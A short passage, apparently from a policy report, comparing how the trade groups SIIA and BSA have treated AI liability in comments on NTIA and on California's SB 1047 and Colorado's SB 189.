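SIIA raised liability again in August 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047 partly because the bill left liability uncertain. Many of NTIA's commenters had also complained about uncertainty. But SIIA's objection does not show which liability rule it would accept.

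BSA (2026) was more explicit in a May letter on Colorado's SB 189, which recommended replacing the bill's "unworkable liability regime" with an accountability framework that would assign obligations according to each company's role. SIIA, by contrast, had asked NTIA to discuss liability separately from accountability.
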